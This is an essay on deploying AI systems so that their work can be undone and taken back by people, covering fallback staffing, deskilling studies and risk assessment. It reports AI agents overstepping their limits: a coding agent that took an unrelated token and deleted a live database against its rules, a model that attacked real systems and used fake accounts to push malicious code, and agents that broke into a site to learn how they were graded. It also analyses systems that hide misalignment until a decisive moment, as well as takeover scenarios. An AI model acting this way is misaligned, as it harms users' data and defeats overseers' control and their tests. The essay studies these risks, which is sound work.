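In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reports that the agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the agent's single command deleted the live database in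 nine seconds. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a model can also produce convincing explanations that are false, so the record of its commands is better evidence. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked, but such rules can only influence a model, not block a command.

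The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them. The newest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

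Railway did recover the data. Abdelwahab, giving the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. By then, PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days.

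Waghmare and Sufi's conditions were only partly met. A record of the earlier state existed, but Crane didn't know about it and couldn't restore that state himself. Customers had also already acted on the loss, and recovering the data didn't undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

Railway already let anyone who deleted a volume through its website undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. Crane said that all of Railway's tokens carried full permissions, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the design made it too easy to create a broad one.

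### Design choices and what they cost

Delayed deletion would have spared PocketOS most of this trouble, and it mainly requires extra storage. A company that deletes 100 gigabytes a day would have to store about 200 extra gigabytes with a 48-hour delay, or 3,000 with a 30-day delay. Two days are enough for a live database, because people would quickly notice its loss, but not for an archive that staff open once a quarter. During the delay, the company also keeps personal data that someone may have asked it to erase. The delay must apply to every way an agent can delete data, and the agent must not be able to shorten it.

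Backups need separate credentials that the agent can't reach, preferably in another account. The organisation pays for the extra copy and has more accounts to manage, and in an emergency it must be able to find someone who holds the key. The agent's own credentials should cover only its current task and expire soon afterwards. In *pocketos got me thinking about what my agents can actually delete*, a developer who switched to short-lived credentials after the PocketOS case reports that spending on the agents' model use rose by about 9 percent. The change also revealed that an agent had been writing to the wrong place unnoticed for two months.

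Holding messages and payments for a set period before sending them gives people or automatic checks time to catch errors. Ten minutes may be enough to find a duplicate payment, but not an error that only appears when the accounts close at the end of the month. If an agent makes 2,000 payments of $50 each day, holding each one for a day means that $100,000 is always waiting, and some suppliers may be paid late. A hold can also stop the agent's work, since an agent that needs a price from a supplier can't continue until its email goes out. One compromise is to release small payments to known suppliers quickly and hold large payments and any that use new bank details.

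Approving an agent's actions takes time and attention, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi's guard also requested approval for compensable actions, and averaged almost 1.6 requests per harmless run. At 1,000 runs a day and 30 seconds per request, that is about 13 hours of work a day. Limiting requests to high-severity actions cut them from 1,904 to 1,087, but the guard then caught only 9 of the 29 attack actions. Saving copies in advance so that the agent could act without approval removed just one request, because only one action in the harmless runs met the conditions.

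People who receive hundreds of harmless requests are likely to start approving them by habit. Aquino cites a Wharton School study in which people tended to accept AI output with little scrutiny, even when it was wrong. Some will switch the requests off. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* notes that Cursor asks for approval before an agent uses an outside tool, but stops asking once the user adds that tool to a list of allowed tools. The prospect of undo may also make people less careful. In a study with 37 participants, Yang and colleagues found that people trusted an agent more when its interface offered more control over recovery, even though its results were the same.

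An approval request should state what is at stake. Crane wants people to confirm a deletion in a way that an agent can't, for instance by typing the volume's name. In his case the name was the same in both environments, so he might well have typed it and lost the database anyway. The request should also have stated that the volume held live customer data and whether a restorable copy existed. An organisation can measure how often reviewers approve out of habit by mixing in a few fake requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.

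Blocking every action that has no known undo avoids the need for reviewers, but it also stops useful work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried this with six models in three kinds of customer service. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. The model that initially scored best did worse in all three kinds of service, and its score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores don't measure how much harm the blocking prevented.

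Finally, an undo has to be tested, because one that seems sound in theory may fail in use. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled saving a change in Git, a system that tracks versions of code, as restorable. When they tested the documented undo during an unfinished merge, it restored the files but not the record of the merge.

A rehearsal should also test how far back the backups go. Railway keeps scheduled daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If an agent corrupts records for ten days before anyone notices, every daily backup from before the fault will be gone, and the latest clean backup may be a week older than the fault.

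Two people could rehearse a restore in half a day each quarter, which would take four person-days a year. They could restore the data to a separate machine, time the process, count the records and check that they can merge in work done since the backup. If PocketOS had rehearsed losing its main storage volume, it would have learned in an afternoon that the newest backup it could reach was three months old.

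## Keeping people and institutions able to take the work back

A rehearsed restore brings back data and software, but then somebody has to do the work. If the school district's marking system fails in its first month, teachers can take over the following Monday, because they were marking the same exercises a few weeks earlier. Suppose it fails in its fourth year instead. By then the district has given teachers other duties for those hours, hired new ones who have never marked a full set of papers, and moved every result into a format that only the system can fill in. Nobody chose to make the marking irreversible. This is Collingridge's entrenchment on a small scale, and it can happen in several ways at once:

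| What changes | Why it blocks a return | What would show it early |
|---|---|---|
| Skills fade | The same people work more slowly or miss more | Their speed and accuracy on cases they handle without the AI |
| Staff leave | Nobody can take the cases or train newcomers | The number of people who did the work unaided in the past three months |
| Records and interfaces change to suit the AI | People can't find or enter what they need | The time one person takes to finish a case with only the files and screens that would remain |
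| Contracts lapse | The old supplier has no duty to come back | The months left on each standby contract, compared with the time a new one would take |
| Users come to depend on the system | Withdrawing it does harm or meets protest | Complaints and lost work when a small group goes without it for a day |

An organisation has to look for these signs deliberately. As long as the AI works well, none of the losses affects its results.

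### What happens to unaided skill

The best-known evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The centres then used the system only on some days, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors did without it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

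In the three months before the doctors got the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

With the AI switched on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3 percent. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI would have concluded that the system raised the rate by about three percentage points, although the doctors had found at least as many adenomas before it was introduced. To measure what an AI system adds, an organisation therefore needs a record of how people performed before they used it.

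The study can't show that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did about three quarters more examinations, so the doctors may have spent less time on each, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, a pattern that chance alone would tend to produce. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, though these were rare. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

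A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found that doctors who used AI for colonoscopies and then stopped had neither lost skill nor learned much from it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found almost no change between the first and last phases.

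The trial is too small to be conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the other doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the AI is gone. If so, the risk is greatest in the first days after a sudden outage, and a plan should assume lower performance then.

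People can't take work back from an AI system if they never learned to do it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, against 67 percent for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need if the assistant failed. The trial covered only one task, so it can't show what happens over a career.

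Workers may also lose track of what the system does. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied accountants who had long relied on software to calculate how much value their company's equipment lost each year. As they came to trust the software, they paid less attention to what it did, kept up less with accounting rules and checked its output less, which made them depend on it more. Workers and managers can both fail to notice this loss of skill.

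When the company switched to a less automated system in 2015, the accountants couldn't list the functions they needed, because they didn't know everything the old software had done. They missed a necessary step for two years, and the balance sheet stopped matching. They recovered by studying the rules and working backwards from the old software's reports, which they could still open. Keeping a retired system readable takes little effort and can save months of work if people have to take over its tasks.

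Some skills aren't worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. A fallback can therefore be a different tool rather than the old manual method, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the AI, which makes a second product built on the same model a poor choice.

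### Two companies that changed their minds

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer-service agents. By May 2025, about a year later, it was recruiting people again. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the company had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with lower quality (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

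Klarna's reversal was smaller than the headlines implied. At that point Klarna had taken on two freelance agents, and a spokesperson said it was otherwise still not replacing people who left. The company could start so small because it had never handed all its customer service work to the chatbot. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes Siemiatkowski on "the few thousand human agents" that the company still outsourced. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot, it soon passed him on to human support.

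In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new AI voice bot, but it reversed the decision within about a month. The bot had supposedly reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Staff reported that calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

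On 21 August, Campbell (2025) reported in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* that the bank had reversed its decision. The bank told Information Age that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the staff. They could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or still take redundancy.

The bank could act quickly because it had started with only 45 of its roughly 2,400 contact-centre jobs and could let the staff stay in them. Staff who saw the workload rising could also take the evidence to a union and a tribunal, whereas the people Michigan wrongly accused of fraud had no such power over the system.

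Customer service is about as favourable a case as an organisation will find. Customers complain within days, a refund or a second call repairs most mistakes, and many people can learn the job in weeks. The doctors in the Polish study averaged almost 28 years' experience, and no hospital could hire replacements in a month.

### When users object or copies escape

An organisation may be able to withdraw a system but find that its users won't accept the withdrawal. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, while others had grown attached to its manner and treated it as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week.

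OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Some users objected again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though that figure understates demand because free users could no longer choose it.

The August withdrawal was part of a product launch, so OpenAI gave up little by restoring the model. A company that withdrew a model because it was harming people could face the same pressure to restore it, possibly more if users enjoyed the harmful trait. In April, OpenAI had rolled back an update that made the same model, GPT-4o, flatter users. Providers can reduce the pressure by announcing an end date when they launch a model and by running the old and new versions side by side for a time. They can also withdraw a model from a small group first to find out who depends on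 it and for what.

Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's machines. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone posted them publicly, and Meta's requests to take down links could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

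Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and they can ignore any safer version released later. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after publication, the only remedy is to strengthen whatever it threatens, for example by fixing the software that the model can attack. Because publication is irreversible, a developer should first offer the model through its own servers, for at least as long as serious faults might take to appear.

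Public weights can, however, make it easier for an organisation that uses AI to keep its work going. Unlike GPT-4o's users, a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep running the version it has tested, even if the developer goes bankrupt or prefers to sell something newer.

### Setting a minimum and paying for it

An organisation can calculate how much fallback capacity it needs from how long people can wait and how long it would take to rebuild a full staff. In an illustrative example, a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 2,000 claims a day. A practised person can decide 20 a day, so the office would need 100 people to decide them all by hand. Hiring and training them would take 60 working days, but the office judges that claimants can wait at most 45.

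Suppose the office keeps enough people to decide a share s of the claims, and they handle claims in order of arrival. If the AI has to go, the longest wait is

longest wait = rebuild time × (1 − s)

With half the staff, for example, the office falls behind by half a day's claims each day, so after 60 days it is 30 days behind. To keep the wait to 45 days, s must be at least 1 − 45/60, or 25 percent, which means 25 people who can decide 500 claims a day. The wait then stays at 45 days until the office finds extra staff to clear the backlog. For claimants who could wait only three days, the share, calculated separately, would be 95 percent.

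The office can also shorten the rebuild time, for instance by keeping written procedures up to date and paying former staff to be on call. Its contract should require the AI supplier to give at least 60 working days' notice (12 weeks) before withdrawing a model. ChatGPT users had about two weeks' notice before GPT-4o's final retirement.

The 25 people need regular practice. The office could employ them mainly on other work it needs done, such as helping claimants, and have each of them decide claims by hand one day in five. On an average day, five people would decide 100 claims, or 5 percent of the total. A computer should pick these claims at random, and the staff shouldn't see the AI's answer. If they received only the unusual cases that the AI passed on, they would get no practice with ordinary ones. Random selection also lets the office continually compare the AI's decisions with people's.

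Practice may not be enough to preserve people's skills. After the doctors in the Polish study started using AI, they still did 47 percent of their examinations without it, but they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The office should therefore have someone independent recheck a sample of the claims decided by hand and compare the error rate with the rate before the AI.

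The office should switch the AI off for a day four times a year. All 25 people decide claims, using only the records and screens they would have in a real withdrawal, and the remaining 1,500 claims wait until the AI returns. If each person decides only 16 claims, the team can handle 20 percent of the work, and the longest wait in a real withdrawal would be 48 days. The office would then need 32 people, or better tools for the 25 it has. It should not widen the AI's use until it meets the minimum again.

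A single day will reveal missing passwords and lost files but not a small decline in accuracy, which is why the regular share matters. It will also miss work that comes round once a year, like the step the accountants didn't know they had to do. Staff can practise year-end tasks on a copy of last year's records.

To estimate what this insurance costs, suppose that a person costs $60,000 a year for 240 working days. A claim decided by hand then costs $12.50. If the AI costs $0.50 per claim, it saves $12 on each, or $5.76 million a year across all claims. Deciding 24,000 claims a year by hand gives up $288,000 of that saving. On the four days without AI, the other 20 people leave their usual work, which costs another $20,000. The total is $308,000 a year, or about 5 percent of the saving. Keeping all 25 people on claims full time would cost $1.44 million.

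If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the office has to withdraw the AI, the premium pays for itself when it prevents $6.16 million of loss per withdrawal. During the 60 days of rebuilding, the 25 people would decide 30,000 claims that would otherwise wait, so the premium breaks even if avoiding the delay is worth about $205 per claim. Paying that much is reasonable if the claim covers someone's rent, but not if it is for a $20 refund. If the chance of withdrawal is only 1 percent, the break-even value rises to over $1,000 per claim.

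This calculation leaves out the harm done if an office without a fallback keeps a faulty system running while it hires staff. If the fault makes 5 percent of decisions wrong, 60 more days would add 6,000 wrong decisions.

### When everyone hands over at once

The office's plan depends on being able to hire 75 people. If ten such offices use the same model and someone finds a serious fault in it, together they will need to hire 750 people in the same month. Each plan may be sound by itself, but the ten can't all work. If the offices have all used AI for a decade, few people anywhere may still know the job.

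*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, depends less on the goodwill of its citizens. People who lose influence in one area also find it harder to keep it in others, because those who hold economic power can use it to shape laws and opinion.

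This can happen even if no AI system is hostile and no single handover is a mistake. Each company or ministry may have good reasons to replace people, especially if its competitors are doing so. But people may eventually lack the income, knowledge and political power to reverse the process, even if most of them want to. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take research, extensive regulation and international coordination.

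*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms behind such scenarios, points out that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who write about gradual disempowerment, assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. There is good reason to doubt this, because AI companies need chip factories, power grids, investors and paying customers, all of which depend on a fairly stable society. If mass unemployment or political conflict disrupted these, AI development might stall while people could still take work back. But the interruption could itself do great damage, particularly if hospitals and benefits offices had no fallback.

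Another objection is that reliable AI could strengthen human control by helping citizens monitor officials or understand laws. This is plausible, but the benefit would go mostly to people who have such systems, and a planner who sequences deployment because AI is unreliable can't count on it.

Gradual disempowerment remains a scenario rather than a measured trend. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank both turned back to people when the AI fell short, which seems to count against the scenario. At the time, though, customers could still go elsewhere, trained staff were still available and, at the bank, workers could still take their employer to a tribunal. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to weaken as AI takes over more work.

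## Moving on to uses whose results come late or cannot be undone

In three years, the school district's AI marking system has made few serious mistakes, and teachers can still go back to marking the work themselves. The supplier now offers to have the same model design the mathematics course for eleven-year-olds. All the evidence for the model comes from marking, where teachers caught errors within days, whereas a flaw in the course would stay hidden until the pupils took their exam at sixteen.

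### What carries over from easier work

Much of the progress so far has been in the district's own tools and knowledge rather than in the model, and this progress carries over best. The district has software that logs every decision, teachers who know how to check marks without seeing the AI's answer, and a list of the faults they have found. If the model often marked down pupils who used an unusual but correct method, reviewers of a course it designs should look for lessons that teach only one way to solve a problem. The district will have to replace some tools, though, because a program that compares two marks for the same paper can't judge a five-year course.

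The model's good behaviour may not carry over to a new job, because the mix of cases will be different. Suppose one case in 10,000 in an agent's present job gives it access to something it shouldn't touch, and it misuses that access half the time. It will go wrong in one case in 20,000 on average, so it has a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 cases without a fault. If one case in five in its next job gives it such access, it will go wrong in one case in ten.

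Some people think most of the danger from AI comes from systems that behave well on nearly all inputs and fail badly on a few. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90 percent confident that today's systems try to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. Even if that never changes, RohanS puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10 percent, because of what systems might do on the few remaining inputs. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt expects more of the risk to come from AIs that have large unintended goals all the time. These are personal guesses, but whichever is right, a record of ordinary work is weak evidence of how a system will behave on rare inputs.

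An agent's record with limited powers also doesn't show how it would use larger ones. An agent limited to $50 refunds has never been able to empty an account, so nobody knows whether it would. Errors are harder to notice when the results of the work come late. Pupils complain about an unfair mark, but an eleven-year-old won't complain that the course has left out something she will need at fifteen.

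A good record therefore justifies a small change in use better than a large one. The district could let the model choose each pupil's exercises for the following week. The pupils, teachers and subject would stay the same, but the results might take a term to appear instead of days. If something went wrong, the district would have a fair idea of the cause because it had changed so little.

### A system that waits

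Short steps work well when a system's faults are unrelated to the stakes. But a misaligned system that can distinguish minor errors from decisive ones has a reason to behave well in every low-stakes case, much as a bookkeeper planning one large theft would keep the petty cash in order. If it misbehaved in a low-stakes case, it would lose its chance to act in the decisive one.

A calculation with invented figures shows how little a clean record helps here. Before any trial, the organisation thinks its system is probably safe, possibly careless and just possibly waiting. It then sees 3,000 cases without serious harm:

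| Kind of system | Chance before the trial | Chance such a system has a clean record | Chance after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 100% | 84% |
| Careless, doing serious harm once in 1,000 cases | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Waiting for a decisive case | 10% | 100% | 14% |

The trial was worthwhile because it cut the chance of having a bad system of either kind from 40 to 16 percent. But it raised the chance that the system is waiting, because it nearly ruled out carelessness. A safe system is still exactly six times as likely as a waiting one, and another million clean cases wouldn't change that.

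Tests that look decisive to the system can change the 14 percent probability that it is waiting. If a waiting system would give itself away in one such test out of 100, then 300 tests without incident would cut that probability to about 0.8 percent. If it would recognise every test, the probability would stay at 14 percent.

Present models don't seem to be good at telling tests from real use. In the incident described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it had decided they were simulated. A system with judgement that poor would find it hard to delay an attack until testing was over. It might attack during a test and get caught, but it might equally attack in the real world.

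However, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Agents that look for the grading rules may learn to behave well only when they are being graded. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026), an organisation that assesses advanced AI systems, warned that models' awareness of being tested could weaken the results of alignment tests.

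Better behaviour in tests can be hard to interpret. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. Improved training would justify a little more trust in the newer models. But if they behaved well because they recognised the test, their good results are less informative than the older model's bad ones, which revealed a real problem.

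### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, took this line of thought furthest in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but if that first critical try fails, nobody will be left to learn from it.

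Yudkowsky expects that scientists would solve the alignment problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He is pessimistic because he thinks they won't get those retries. His argument is an extreme version of the case for starting with reversible work, but it also implies that this method stops working once mistakes can't be undone.

He gives several reasons why practice on safe systems may not be enough. Developers can train a system only under conditions where its mistakes don't kill them, and then have to hope that its good behaviour extends to conditions where its mistakes would. Some problems may not appear until a system is dangerous, such as a system changing its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If that problem emerges about midway through the sequence of problems, he reasons, about half of them will first appear after systems can already deceive. This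 is only a guess, as he acknowledges. Developers could provoke later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee them all, reproduce them accurately and find remedies that still work when the problems arise in dangerous systems.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found the idea of a first critical try less distinctive than it sounds. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, since they couldn't learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned. This worries nobody, because poison is so unlikely. To show that a first critical try is dangerous, you have to show that failure is reasonably likely, not just that there would be no second chance.

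Carlsmith also replies that developers can still learn from failures short of catastrophe. For example, they might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from its methods. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising under safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. The key question is whether developers can practise this way with AI.

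He ties the critical try to the moment when AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried, and distinguishes four ways this could come about:

| Who could take over | What a disaster would require | How hard the position is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent alone | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough, and worth working towards |
| Several agents able to coordinate | They all try together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
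| Several agents acting separately within a short time | They all seek power in that time | Harder still, because cutting the links between them doesn't prevent it |
| Several agents acting separately over a long time | They all seek power at some point | Easier than over a short time, because people can notice and correct one attempt before the next |

The last two rows differ only in how much time people have to respond, so quick detection and a tested rollback help even against the scenarios that worry Yudkowsky. The table also shows that rating each use separately can miss their combined risk. A hospital, a bank and a power company might each sensibly decide to use agents built on the same model, and together make the scenario in the third row more likely.

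Carlsmith leaves open the hardest question, whether people can learn enough about an AI's motives in low-stakes conditions if the AI is actively working against them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more hopeful. It proposes that even if nobody can solve alignment for early systems of broadly human ability, developers can catch and fix misaligned models, provided they build and test the safeguards in advance. The plan is sound for failures that people can see and still correct. It can't help with an error that is irreversible the first time it happens, so developers relying on this plan would have to ensure that the system couldn't make such errors.

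### Safe because it can't, or safe because it won't

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer uses an early record. The company argues, partly from its experience with earlier models, that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't found. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It judges that it is likely to prevent catastrophic harm if the misalignment is already known or limited to certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. Anthropic states several limits to its assessment, including that models' abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

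METR's evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

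A system that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe with every improvement, while the confidence of the organisation using it keeps growing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

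Permission based on a model's limited ability should therefore state which ability the model lacks, and should lapse when a new model might have it. If the district lets an agent reorganise pupils' records because tests show the agent can't get past the access controls, the district has to repeat those tests before each update. A fixed expiry date also helps. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She also notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks.

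### Early measures, and a tutoring experiment that shows how they mislead

Even if the model's motives are good, the district needs a proxy measure for the five years before the exam. The obvious choice is one it has checked against exam results. The district could compare earlier pupils' scores on a test at twelve with their exam results at sixteen to see how well the test predicted them.

But test scores at twelve may not predict results at sixteen under the new course as they did under the old one. Pupils used to score well at twelve because they understood fractions, which also helped them at sixteen. If the AI's course raises scores in some other way, the prediction fails, however well it worked for the previous ten year groups.

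Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a clear case in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had the same underlying model, GPT-4, but came with instructions designed to protect learning. A comparison group had no AI. The researchers then took the AI away and compared how the students did on their own. With the comparison group's grades set at 100, the results were:

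| | Practice grades | Later grades without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | Close to 100 |

GPT Base lowered attainment by a sixth, but a school that looked only at practice grades would have concluded that it raised attainment by almost half. Students had GPT-4's help during practice, so those grades didn't measure what the school wanted to know, which was how well students could do alone. The researchers think students used GPT Base as a crutch.

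GPT Tutor ranked ahead of GPT Base on both practice grades and later grades. A school using practice grades to choose between the two would have picked the better one, but it would have expected a gain of 127 percent and got roughly none. An early measure can rank two versions of a product correctly and still be misleading about whether to use either.

Other studies are more mixed. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. The difference between the two kinds of hint wasn't significant, but the groups may have been too small to detect a modest one. A hint leaves the learner with work to do, as GPT Tutor was meant to, so the result fits Bastani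 and colleagues' finding that design matters.

Newer work adds to the worry about measures that merely feel encouraging. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* (2026), trainee teachers who prepared for class with AI ended up with a better attitude to learning than those who prepared by reading, but designed worse lessons. FutureEd reports on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper, and describes a growing body of evidence that students are using AI to skip the thinking that learning requires. However, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no reliable sign that the measured effect of AI depended on the kind of test or how long the teaching lasted. That counts against the idea that quick measures always mislead, although a pooled average can hide individual failures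 as large as GPT Base's.

For its new course, the district should test pupils without AI, on problems that are not in the course and that its designer has not seen, and test them again a year later. When the first pupils to take the course reach sixteen, the district should check whether the early tests predicted their exam results. Until then, it is assuming that they will, because it found that early tests predicted exam results for a different course.

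### Replaying decisions whose outcomes are known

For decisions about individual cases, such as loans or diagnoses, an organisation can give the system old files with the outcomes removed and see what it would have decided. This can show in a week what would take years to learn from a live trial. The results can mislead when the future does not resemble the past, as happened with Zillow's tests on past house prices.

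Another difficulty is that the files show only the results of the decisions people made. Imagine a bank that received 10,000 loan applications and approved 6,000, and 5 percent of those loans later defaulted. In a replay, the AI also approves 6,000. It and the bank both approved 5,000 of the same applications, and 4 percent of those loans defaulted. The AI would have refused the other 1,000 that the bank approved, and 10 percent of those defaulted, so refusing them looks like good judgement.

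But the AI would also have lent to 1,000 people whom the bank turned away, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The AI does better than the bank's staff if fewer than 10 percent of them would have defaulted, and worse if more would have. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of such applicants, but it would then have to wait to see whether they repay, which it hoped to avoid.

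Replays of slow decisions are also less reliable if the model's training data includes the outcomes. To see how a decision turned out after five years, the organisation needs cases at least five years old, and a model trained on last year's internet may have been trained on reports of how the famous ones ended. Private files are therefore safer to use than public cases. A replay can't test the curriculum at all, because no past pupil took the AI's course.

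### Running beside people

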